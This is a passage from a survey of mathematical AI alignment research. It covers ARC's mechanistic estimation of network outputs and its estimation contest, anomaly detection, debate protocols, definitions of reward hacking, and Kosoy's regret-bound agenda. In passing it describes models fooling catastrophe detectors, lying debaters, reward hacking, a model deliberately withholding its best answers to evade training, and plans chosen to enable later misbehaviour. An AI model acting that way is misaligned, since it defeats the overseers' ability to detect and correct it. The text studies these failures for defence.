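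With one hidden layer, this takes no sampling. For example, if a unit receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, the sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so after ReLU it averages 1/√(2π), about 0.40. Repeating this for every unit and applying the final weights gives the exact answer. In deeper layers, the units are correlated with one another and the sums are no longer exactly normal, so Wu and colleagues track *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a normal distribution. Their algorithm works through the network one layer at a time and mostly ignores cumulants above some order K. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows.

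For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of the method achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), if ε² is at most about 1/n². Sampling takes about n times as long. They tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units in each layer, measuring error against an estimate from about 17 billion samples. For the same amount of arithmetic, the method's error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

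The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues changed the final step so that the average output became the probability that a unit exceeds a high threshold. They allowed their algorithm about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples takes. With this budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below 1/5,695. At a probability 100 times lower, about two in a million, sampling has a typical error of around 1,000% of the true value, while their algorithm's was under 30%. Their algorithm continued to beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695.

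These results are impressive for a problem that nearly everyone would solve by sampling, but they have limits. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as networks get deeper without limit, or when estimates for a narrow network must be very accurate. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

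The Alignment Research Center has tried similar methods on other problems with random inputs. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that they roughly match sampling or beat it when estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has, but do worse than sampling on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that produced the network. If they are right, it should be possible, for instance, to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

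### A prize for better estimates

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest on the problem of random networks with the company AIcrowd. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a warm-up task on networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units each, about the depth at which Wu and colleagues' method began to work less well. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers in June and the total prize money to over $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes the final phase, which used networks 16 layers deep and 1,024 units wide and closed to submissions on 17 October. Entrants in that phase had a budget of 2⁴¹ arithmetic operations for each network, roughly enough to run 65,000 inputs through it.

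AIcrowd ranks entries by mean squared error, with a bonus of up to a factor of two for using less than the full budget. The final ranking depends on networks that no contestant has seen. The centre encouraged contestants to use language models, partly to find out how much progress AI can make on a question with a clear numerical score.

The rules allow any method, mechanistic or not, although the centre expected the best entries to avoid sampling. Nobody has to decide what "mechanistic" means, so the contest is far easier to judge than the principle behind it. But a winning entry might not support the principle. In the warm-up round, the leading entries seem to have combined the centre's cumulant method with small networks trained to correct its estimates, and a correction learned from examples is not obviously a deduction from structure.

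### From random networks to trained ones

The centre compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each step of training is an inductive step. The average output of a random network has no practical use in itself. The cumulant method works on random networks because the low-order cumulants contain nearly all the information. Training may make particular high-order cumulants important, and the explanation π would have to specify which ones the estimator should track.

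The Alignment Research Center is a long way from doing this. The random networks with four hidden layers in Wu and colleagues' tests have about 330,000 weights. The centre's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of small trained models, including one with 432 parameters. The centre writes that it would consider matching sampling with a mechanistic estimate for most of the larger models, including that one, "a major research breakthrough".

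An explanation is also only useful if a developer can find it. The centre therefore has a second version of the principle, "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, there should be an explaining algorithm that produces π in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. If explaining a model costs as much as training it, developers would pay twice as much for each model, which the centre considers a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe.

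The explaining algorithm would have access to the training process because the network's structure may be impossible to recover from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated, or scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. If training produced weights like this, studying them afterwards would be hopeless. An obfuscated program can still have a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the random choices used to scramble it. A verifier could check this explanation by repeating the scrambling and comparing the results. A record of training might similarly explain a network by showing each piece of structure as it entered the weights.

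The centre's researcher says that this part of the agenda contains many "half-baked thoughts" and that the centre does not fully understand any non-trivial example. The current best guess is that π should be some kind of compressed description of the weights. For example, AlphaZero is an enormous network, but a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce it.

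### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he doubted that its plans could work. He published his objections in a series of posts, which ARC recommends to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

One objection to the no-coincidence principle itself comes from the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. The centre must therefore hold that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

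Matolcsi was more worried about facts that a model picks up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, which nothing inside the network explains, so an explanation of the network has to treat this pairing as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" can also be treated as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi could see no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

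A search for explanations could also waste effort on ones the model hasn't learned. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that matters for deception.

Paul Christiano, who returned to the centre in 2026 as its executive director, replies that the plan has changed. The centre now expects to explain everything inside a purely computational system, such as how much worse a particular chess program does after losing a queen. It allows brute facts only about data from the outside world, and prefers simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" is very simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also thinks the search no longer has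 to separate the details worth explaining from the rest. The explanation covers the model's structure, and the estimator handles unstructured details by spending more time on them.

This is a good answer in principle to the worry about drawing a line, because it replaces a judgement about what needs explaining with a preference for simple facts. It also makes the plan more ambitious, because the centre now has to explain all of a network's structure. Nobody has tested the answer on a model trained on real data, and Christiano expects to do so only after the centre can explain networks in purely computational settings.

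Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about zero, and said that his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives a chance of about 10% that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. If the project is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that the centre will know within 6 to 12 months.

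### Something to align to

An estimator needs a defined quantity to estimate. The training scheme assumes a detector that recognizes catastrophes, but a model smarter than the detector might fool it. More generally, the centre's researcher writes that the plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs or states of the world are, even if the function is slow and impractical. The centre has spent very little time on this problem recently, and the researcher considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

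The researcher suggests scoring an AI by its user's eventual judgement. The AI would help users according to their present preferences and leave hard questions to their future selves. The scoring function would then have to distinguish actions that improve the world from actions that merely persuade the user that it has improved. Dewey's value learners faced the same difficulty with leading questions, and better estimates of a network's behaviour don't remove it.

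The Alignment Research Center proposes mechanistic anomaly detection to deal with a detector that a model can fool. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the SmartVault. Developers first find the normal reason why the predicted footage shows a diamond, using scenes where nobody has tampered with the camera. They then test whether that reason still applies to a new scene. If a photograph has replaced the diamond, the footage looks the same but has a different cause.

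The training scheme could use this directly. Let C(M(x)) be 1 if the detector reports a catastrophe on input x, and let A(x) be 1 if it reports none but for an unusual reason. Instead of minimizing the average of C(M(x)), developers would minimize

E[max(C(M(x)), A(x))],

so that the model gains nothing by fooling the detector in a new way.

"The same reason" is hard to define. Suppose a locked door protects the diamond in every training scene, and in a new scene the lock fails but a guard stops the thief, so the diamond is safe for an unusual reason. A definition strict enough to flag the photograph might also flag the guard, and a looser one might miss both. Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents anomaly detection as one of two tasks meant to make concrete the idea of a sufficient explanation, which had always been "a little fuzzy".

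The centre's researcher wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the hope for anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and could not even begin to describe how it would work. *MAD Agenda*, a separate post, aims to propose mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. The centre has mostly put anomaly detection on hold while its researchers study why models perform well.

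## Debate: oversight stated in complexity theory

Debate predates anomaly detection as a proposal for dealing with a model that can fool its overseers. A second AI, as capable as the first, tries to point out what the judge has missed. Whether a weak judge can supervise a strong system then becomes a question in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them.

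### Two players and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

To see what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and gave the players unlimited computing power. Alone, H can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. If Alice may offer one statement as evidence, H can decide any question in NP. If Bob may then reply, H can decide whether Alice has a statement that no reply by Bob defeats, which seems to be harder still. Each extra statement adds another level to this hierarchy of problems.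 When the number of statements can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, debate with optimal play covers all of *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and almost certainly many harder problems, such as working out who wins from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows how to write every PSPACE problem as a game of this kind.

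Counting primes shows how the game works. There are 11 primes up to 32, but suppose Alice says 12. She must then split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Range in dispute | True counts for the halves | Alice's counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 6 + 5 | 6 + 6 | 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 3 + 2 | 3 + 3 | 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 0 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 25–28 |
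| 25–28 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 27 |

H checks that 27 is 3 × 9, and Bob wins. H has done five additions and tested one number. If Alice had said 11 and answered truthfully throughout, she would have been right about the final number whichever path Bob chose. For primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the game takes only 1,000 rounds.

H doesn't have to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out every step of the calculation that H would use to pick the winner, and Bob points to one faulty step. If that calculation is a circuit of m gates, H reads about log₂ m bits to find the gate and three more to check it, which makes 23 bits for a million gates. The paper gives a figure of around 20 queries for any problem with a million-bit input. That is too optimistic, since a circuit with a trillion gates would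 need 43, though 43 is still very few.

If H were a known algorithm, a single untrusted AI would be enough. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. His method turns the calculation into algebra, which requires its code. Nobody has the code for human judgement, so researchers usually model it as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The main mathematical reason for having a second player is that the theorem about debate still holds when the calculation can consult an arbitrary oracle, while Shamir's theorem fails.

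### Making honesty affordable

To catch Alice's lie about the primes, Bob had to know which half of each range she had miscounted. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Real AI systems can't run that many steps, so a theorem that assumes the players can gives little evidence about whether honesty wins in debates between real systems.

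Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore limited the honest player to polynomial time. Suppose a machine can answer a question in T steps, some of which consult human judgement. They prove that there is a debate in which

- the honest player needs only O(T log T) time;
- the judge needs O(l log T) time, where l is the length of a question to the oracle;
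- the judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large T is;
- the honest player always wins, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For example, if Alice drafts a long contract and justifies every passage, a lawyer acting as judge has to read only the passage Bob objects to. The theorem also covers problems where Alice first has to come up with a plan, as long as she can justify it in steps that people could check.

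Since people disagree, a second version lets the oracle answer at random. Alice might say that 75% of experts would find a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls experts and compares the result with her figure. The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how far a small shift in people's answers can move the final conclusion. The honest player wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate raises this probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked this version in Lean. For a fixed K, the number of judgements is constant, but it can be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the written protocol require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The Lean version uses different constants, and nobody seems to have tried to make them small.

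A more basic limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that people could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. The 2018 game avoided this by letting the players repeatedly divide a claim and expand only the disputed part. A programmer defending a large software change, for example, would rather answer Bob's doubts about one function than document every line in advance.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

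Dividing a claim into smaller ones can fail to expose a lie when neither player has unlimited computing power. Let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers up to √x into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one. If he picks an interval at random each round and Alice divides it into ten more, the chance that his interval still contains the factor after d rounds is 1 in 10^d. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so nobody can find the false claim by discovering what she knows.

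This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because Alice can construct her argument in moments, but Bob would have to break a widely used form of encryption to refute it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had come up in debate experiments.

In their response, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

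1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small payment if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
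5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and they repeat the process. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the example with x, Bob can say that each interval has a 0.9 chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one contains one. Alice's best option is to choose an interval at random and say that 0.9 is too low. If someone then settled the matter correctly, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of

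0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Her ignorance of the flaw's location, which protected her before, now stops her from earning anything.

An honest Alice needs protection too, because Bob could answer a correct argument by casting slight doubt on every part of it. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose we conclude that a drug works if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. Reversing the conclusion would take errors in 17 of those 66, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 studies support the drug, one error is enough and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its q steps, as a mathematical proof usually does, has ρ = q.

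With d rounds of division, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who knows the answers to her subclaims and argues stably expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. They also prove that for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that keeps her average earnings below

Pr(Alice is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as Bob's computing power allows. Suppose Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then plays his best reply, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. If stable arguments are almost always available, Alice gives the correct answer with probability above 1 − 5ε. If they aren't, she may lose with a true argument, but she still can't profit from a false one.

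The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which seems optimistic. The bound on the size of his strategy is proportional to q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With three subclaims at each step, ρ = 1.5, ten rounds and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 10¹³ × n calls to Alice's abilities, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper limit, and Bob may need far fewer.

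The original main theorem was also wrong, because its definition of stability used the probability of each answer given the previous answers. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

### Open questions and two answers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems that predates the results of 2026, includes ten on debate. Among other things, it asks:

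- whether stability has the right definition;
- whether Bob can manage with less computation;
- whether the players could again make counterarguments, as they did in 2018;
- how to handle arguments with a few unstable steps, as most real ones have;
- how to stop players from exploiting people's systematic errors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) largely answered the first two. In its protocol, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either picks one subclaim for the next round or shows that her argument is too unstable, in which case she loses. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

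Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0, such that any set of subclaims whose reversal would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He uses weights with the smallest possible sum, which is ρ, the same number as before, and picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, correcting all her mistakes would reverse it, so those mistakes have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the drug example, each of the 66 favourable studies gets a weight of 1/17. Over d rounds, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, while an honest Alice with stable arguments never loses.

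Suppose ρ is 4, each claim has 99 subclaims and there are three rounds. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 human judgements. A lie has at least a 1 in 64 chance of losing each debate, so 293 debates, with one judgement each, expose it with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that if each step has a ρ of at least 4, any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least 63 judgements to be right 99% of the time. Without some further assumption about human judgement, an unstable argument therefore takes many judgements to check under any protocol. To avoid this problem for mathematical subclaims, the 2025 paper suggests having the players write proofs in Lean and using debate for the rest.

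The new guarantee applies to every question, whereas the 2025 theorem allowed errors on a small fraction of them, possibly the most important ones. Honesty is now also the best strategy whatever the other player does. Bob needs no knowledge of the subject, because he only solves an optimization problem about the structure of Alice's argument and picks at random, which an ordinary program could do.

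Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second player. They object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Their methods work with one prover if the conclusion stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, and they need on the order of 1/ε judgements. The most efficient version relies on cryptography and protects only against provers limited to polynomial time. Their methods also need an exact description of the whole calculation at the start, while Li and colleagues let Alice divide her claims as she goes. Both papers use spot checks instead of a clever opponent, and both need arguments that tolerate some mistakes.

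### When the judge is wrong, or there is no right answer

These theorems all define the correct answer to the simplest questions as whatever the oracle returns. The oracle stands for human judgement, so the proofs show that debate finds the answer that human judgement implies. If nearly everyone misreads a certain kind of evidence, a player whose argument relies on that mistake counts as honest.

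Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, choosing better judges, or identifying the questions that people can't judge. Votes and stability both help with scattered errors. The verdict on the drug is still correct if judges wrongly accept 16 of the 66 favourable studies. But if a shared misconception leads them to accept 20, the verdict is wrong, and more votes won't correct it. The UK AI Security Institute points out that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time. It also asks whether training should give more weight to confident raters, which would help only if people were less confident when they were wrong.

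The theorems also assume that every question has a correct yes-or-no answer. Some questions may not, such as the 2018 paper's example, "Where should I go on vacation?" The institute warns that if no perfect answer exists, "the debate could output anything". It wants a weaker guarantee that the AI gives its honest best guess, but so far it has only a first attempt at defining honesty for this purpose. Other tasks have many good answers. If an AI asked for a research plan had a hundred equally good options, it could choose one that also makes some later misbehaviour easier, and a judge who compares plans only on quality would have no reason to object.

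### Whether training finds the winning strategies

A proof that honesty wins does not show that training will produce honest players. Irving and colleagues described one way training could fail. Both players learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first player that starts lying again. In their experiment, two players argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. The experiment did not test for this failure, because the players chose their pixels by searching ahead with full access to the judge and didn't have to learn anything.

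The proof for the prover-estimator protocol constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but nobody could use the procedure to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that he stays close to his best reply, which is sensible but not guaranteed to work.

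The October protocol removes this difficulty because Bob has nothing to learn, but Alice still has to learn. With ρ = 4 and ten rounds, the theorem guarantees only that a lie loses one debate in 4¹⁰, or about a million. Honesty is then the best strategy, but by a margin so small that training could easily miss it. The proofs also assume that the players are trying to win, whereas the institute's list includes the case of a model that deliberately holds back its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. For such a model, the best strategy in the game is irrelevant.

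## Alignment as a provable guarantee on performance

A debate protocol rewards good answers to a judge's questions. Other researchers want to prove that a system performs nearly as well as it could have on the true objective. The proof requires either a definition of the true objective or a known relationship between it and the proxy that developers use in training.

### When a proxy can mislead

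Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average by the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total by the proxy. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In that case, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score but lowers true performance. An unhackable proxy may give the same score to two policies that differ in true performance, as long as it never scores the worse one higher.

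This sounds easy to achieve. Suppose the fruit robot has three policies:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A: serve a ripe orange | 10 | 10 |
| B: serve a bruised apple | 6 | 0 |
| C: serve nothing | 0 | 0 |

The proxy assigns a bruised apple a value of 0, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable over these three policies. If the robot can also toss a coin each morning and serve an orange on heads and nothing on tails, this new policy has an average value of 5 under both the proxy and H. The proxy scores it above the apple, 5 to 0, while H scores the apple higher, 6 to 5.

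A more accurate proxy has the same fault unless it is perfect. If the proxy assigns the apple a value of 5.9, a robot that serves an orange with probability 0.595 and nothing otherwise scores 5.95 by both measures. The proxy ranks this policy above serving the apple, but H prefers the apple. Only a value of exactly 6 prevents every such error, and the proxy then ranks all policies as H does.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on a policy's total reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. The result also holds when the set includes only policies that are close to optimal, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

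With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist. But *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the work, explains that they are unlikely to help in practice, since they exist essentially because the true reward can be changed very slightly without reversing the ranking of any two policies on the list.

The definition is very strict. The proxy that values the apple at 5.9 loses H only 0.05 in that comparison, but it counts as hackable, just like a proxy that leads to disaster. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, which training would probably never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. In an earlier experimental study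 they cite, hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a less strict definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the one a system follows before further training. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy serves an orange, a bruised apple and nothing equally often, for an average true reward of 5.33. The proxy in the table has a correlation of about 0.80 with the true reward, and maximizing it means serving an orange every day, worth 10, so it isn't hackable in this sense. If we add an action that the reference policy never takes, with a proxy value of 11 and a true value of −100, the correlation stays at 0.80, but maximizing the proxy now earns −100, so the proxy is hackable.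 This definition picks out the cases people worry about, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules them out for rewards corrected by its method.

Both definitions represent human values as the true reward function, which the theory takes as given. It also assumes that some reward for states and actions can represent what H wants. If so, the 2022 theorem implies that a reward developers use to specify a narrow task is a hackable proxy for people's broader values. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe setting, and then validating the policy before deployment.

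### Regret, and mistakes that nobody can undo

Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out a research programme to build a mathematical theory of agents that people could use to prove that a particular AI design is aligned. It starts from AIXI, but Kosoy wants guarantees that hold in each possible world, not just on average across them.

The usual guarantee of this kind is a *regret bound*. If V* is the daily reward that the best policy for the true world would earn, then the regret after T days is

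R_T = T·V* − (the learner's expected total reward).

The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of days, T, in every world in some class. If regret equals √T, for example, the learner loses 100 units over 10,000 days, or 0.01 a day, and 1,000 units over a million days, or 0.001 a day. In the long run, its daily average is almost as good as if it had known from the start which world it was in.

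A single irreversible choice can make such a bound impossible. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors on its first day. In world 1, the left door leads to a reward of 1 every day from then on and the right door leads to 0. In world 2, the rewards are swapped. A robot that goes left with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)T in world 1 and pT in world 2, so its regret is at least T/2 in one of them. No algorithm can do better, because the robot can't go back once it learns which world it is in.

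Standard theory avoids this by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake, which leaves out the mistakes that matter most for safety. One of Kosoy's suggestions is to give the agent some actions that people already know to be safe. The agent would use these to discover more safe actions, and the theorem would compare its performance only with that of the best policy it could discover this way. Kosoy concedes that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses could probably identify safe actions only approximately.

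Regret bounds can also be weak when every mistake is reversible, because an agent can need many attempts to learn a small amount of information. Suppose it gets no reward until it guesses a 30-bit password. It will need about 540 million guesses on average. Kosoy proposes treating a random password as bad luck rather than as something a good learner should have learned, and has sketched how a bound might distinguish the two.

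### Worlds the agent cannot describe

Most regret bounds assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world it studies. Its hypotheses have to be simple enough for it to compute with, but the world contains people and machines at least as complicated as the agent. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation ever finishes.

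In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism as a theory designed to solve this problem. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world. For each action, it gives a whole set of probability distributions over outcomes, and an imaginary adversary may choose a different member of the set each day. If h(x) is the set for action x and r is the reward, the value of the action is its worst case,

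v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r].

The best action is the one with the highest v_h(x). V* is now that highest value under the true hypothesis, so the learner is compared with an agent that knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do.

Suppose the robot buys from one of two market stalls each day. The hypothesis is that 70% of the second stall's fruit is good, while the share of good fruit at the first stall can vary arbitrarily from day to day between 60% and 90%. The worst cases are 0.6 for the first stall and 0.7 for the second, so V* is 0.7. A robot that always uses the second stall has no regret, even if 90% of the first stall's fruit is good every day and the robot would have got 0.2 more there.

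This guarantee gets stronger when the agent also has sharper hypotheses. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that the agent must have low regret against each true one. If the robot's hypotheses also include "at least 85% of the first stall's fruit is good", and this is true, the robot must end up averaging about 0.85. It can rely on any regularity it can describe, without a correct model of the stallholder.

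Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret for a general class of these problems. The bounds don't match exactly, but they determine when regret can grow as T raised to a power less than 1. For an agent that learns over many short episodes in a world with a limited number of states, they reduced the growth in regret from T^(2/3) to √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their algorithm needs an impractical amount of computation.

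*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a case where an efficient algorithm exists. The agent's action is a point in a ball, the outcome is a point in another ball, and the reward is linear in both the action and the outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. These equations may leave much of the average outcome undetermined, and the adversary can choose anything they allow.

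A simpler version of the algorithm shows how this can work:

1. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of action and average outcome it currently considers possible.
2. It picks the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best, and repeats that action n times.
3. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts small, so the agent is too optimistic at first. Each surprise increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, which limits the number of surprises to roughly log n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is n + T/√n. With T = 1,000,000 rounds and n = 10,000, that comes to 20,000. The full algorithm reduces it to about √T, or 1,000, and still runs in polynomial time. No algorithm can improve on √T growth, because these problems include a standard one for which other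 researchers had already proved that limit.

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slight generalizations are NP-hard, which suggests that there isn't much room to extend the result. They call the result a small step towards alignment, which seems right. Choices in their model have no lasting consequences, so the model contains no traps. The agent also knows the formula for its reward, so someone has already put human values into r. A robot rewarded for an empty plate could satisfy the regret bound and still tip all the fruit into the bin.

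### The user's goals as a formula

Kosoy's programme does include a candidate definition of alignment, called Criterion A. An AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximizes

E_P[U],

where U is the user's utility function and P is the user's own beliefs. It may seem strange to prefer the user's beliefs to more accurate ones. But the AI would start from those beliefs and then update them on evidence the user doesn't have. If H thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and the AI can see a satellite picture, the AI should reason as H would after seeing it. An AI with a very different prior might conclude that it is living in a simulation whose operators reward strange behaviour, and act on a theory that H would never have accepted.

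Criterion A is exact once someone supplies U and P. Kosoy hopes to get them from a measure of how "agentic" a policy is. The measure looks for a utility function and prior under which the policy performs well, and penalizes complicated ones. A utility function that rewards H for doing whatever H did would score badly, since it is about as complicated as H's behaviour. The anti-rational explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described also fail, because a policy gets credit only for achieving a utility function. The measure therefore assumes that people are mostly trying to get what they want.

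The measure doesn't necessarily pick out a single utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if an AIXI agent with a known prior behaves optimally for two computable utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* questioned this, and Kosoy agreed that it was "obviously false" as stated. Suppose an agent can take an apple or an orange and always takes the orange. If we change its utility function so that everything that happens after it takes an apple has the lowest possible value, it will behave exactly as before. We therefore can't infer from its behaviour how much it values what would happen after it took an apple. Some weaker version of the conjecture may still be true.

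Kosoy has also outlined an AI design that might satisfy Criterion A. The design, called Physicalist Superimitation in the 2023 account, would work through each hypothesis about the universe as follows:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Identify the user, for example as the agent in the closest two-way causal contact with the AI when it is first switched on.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

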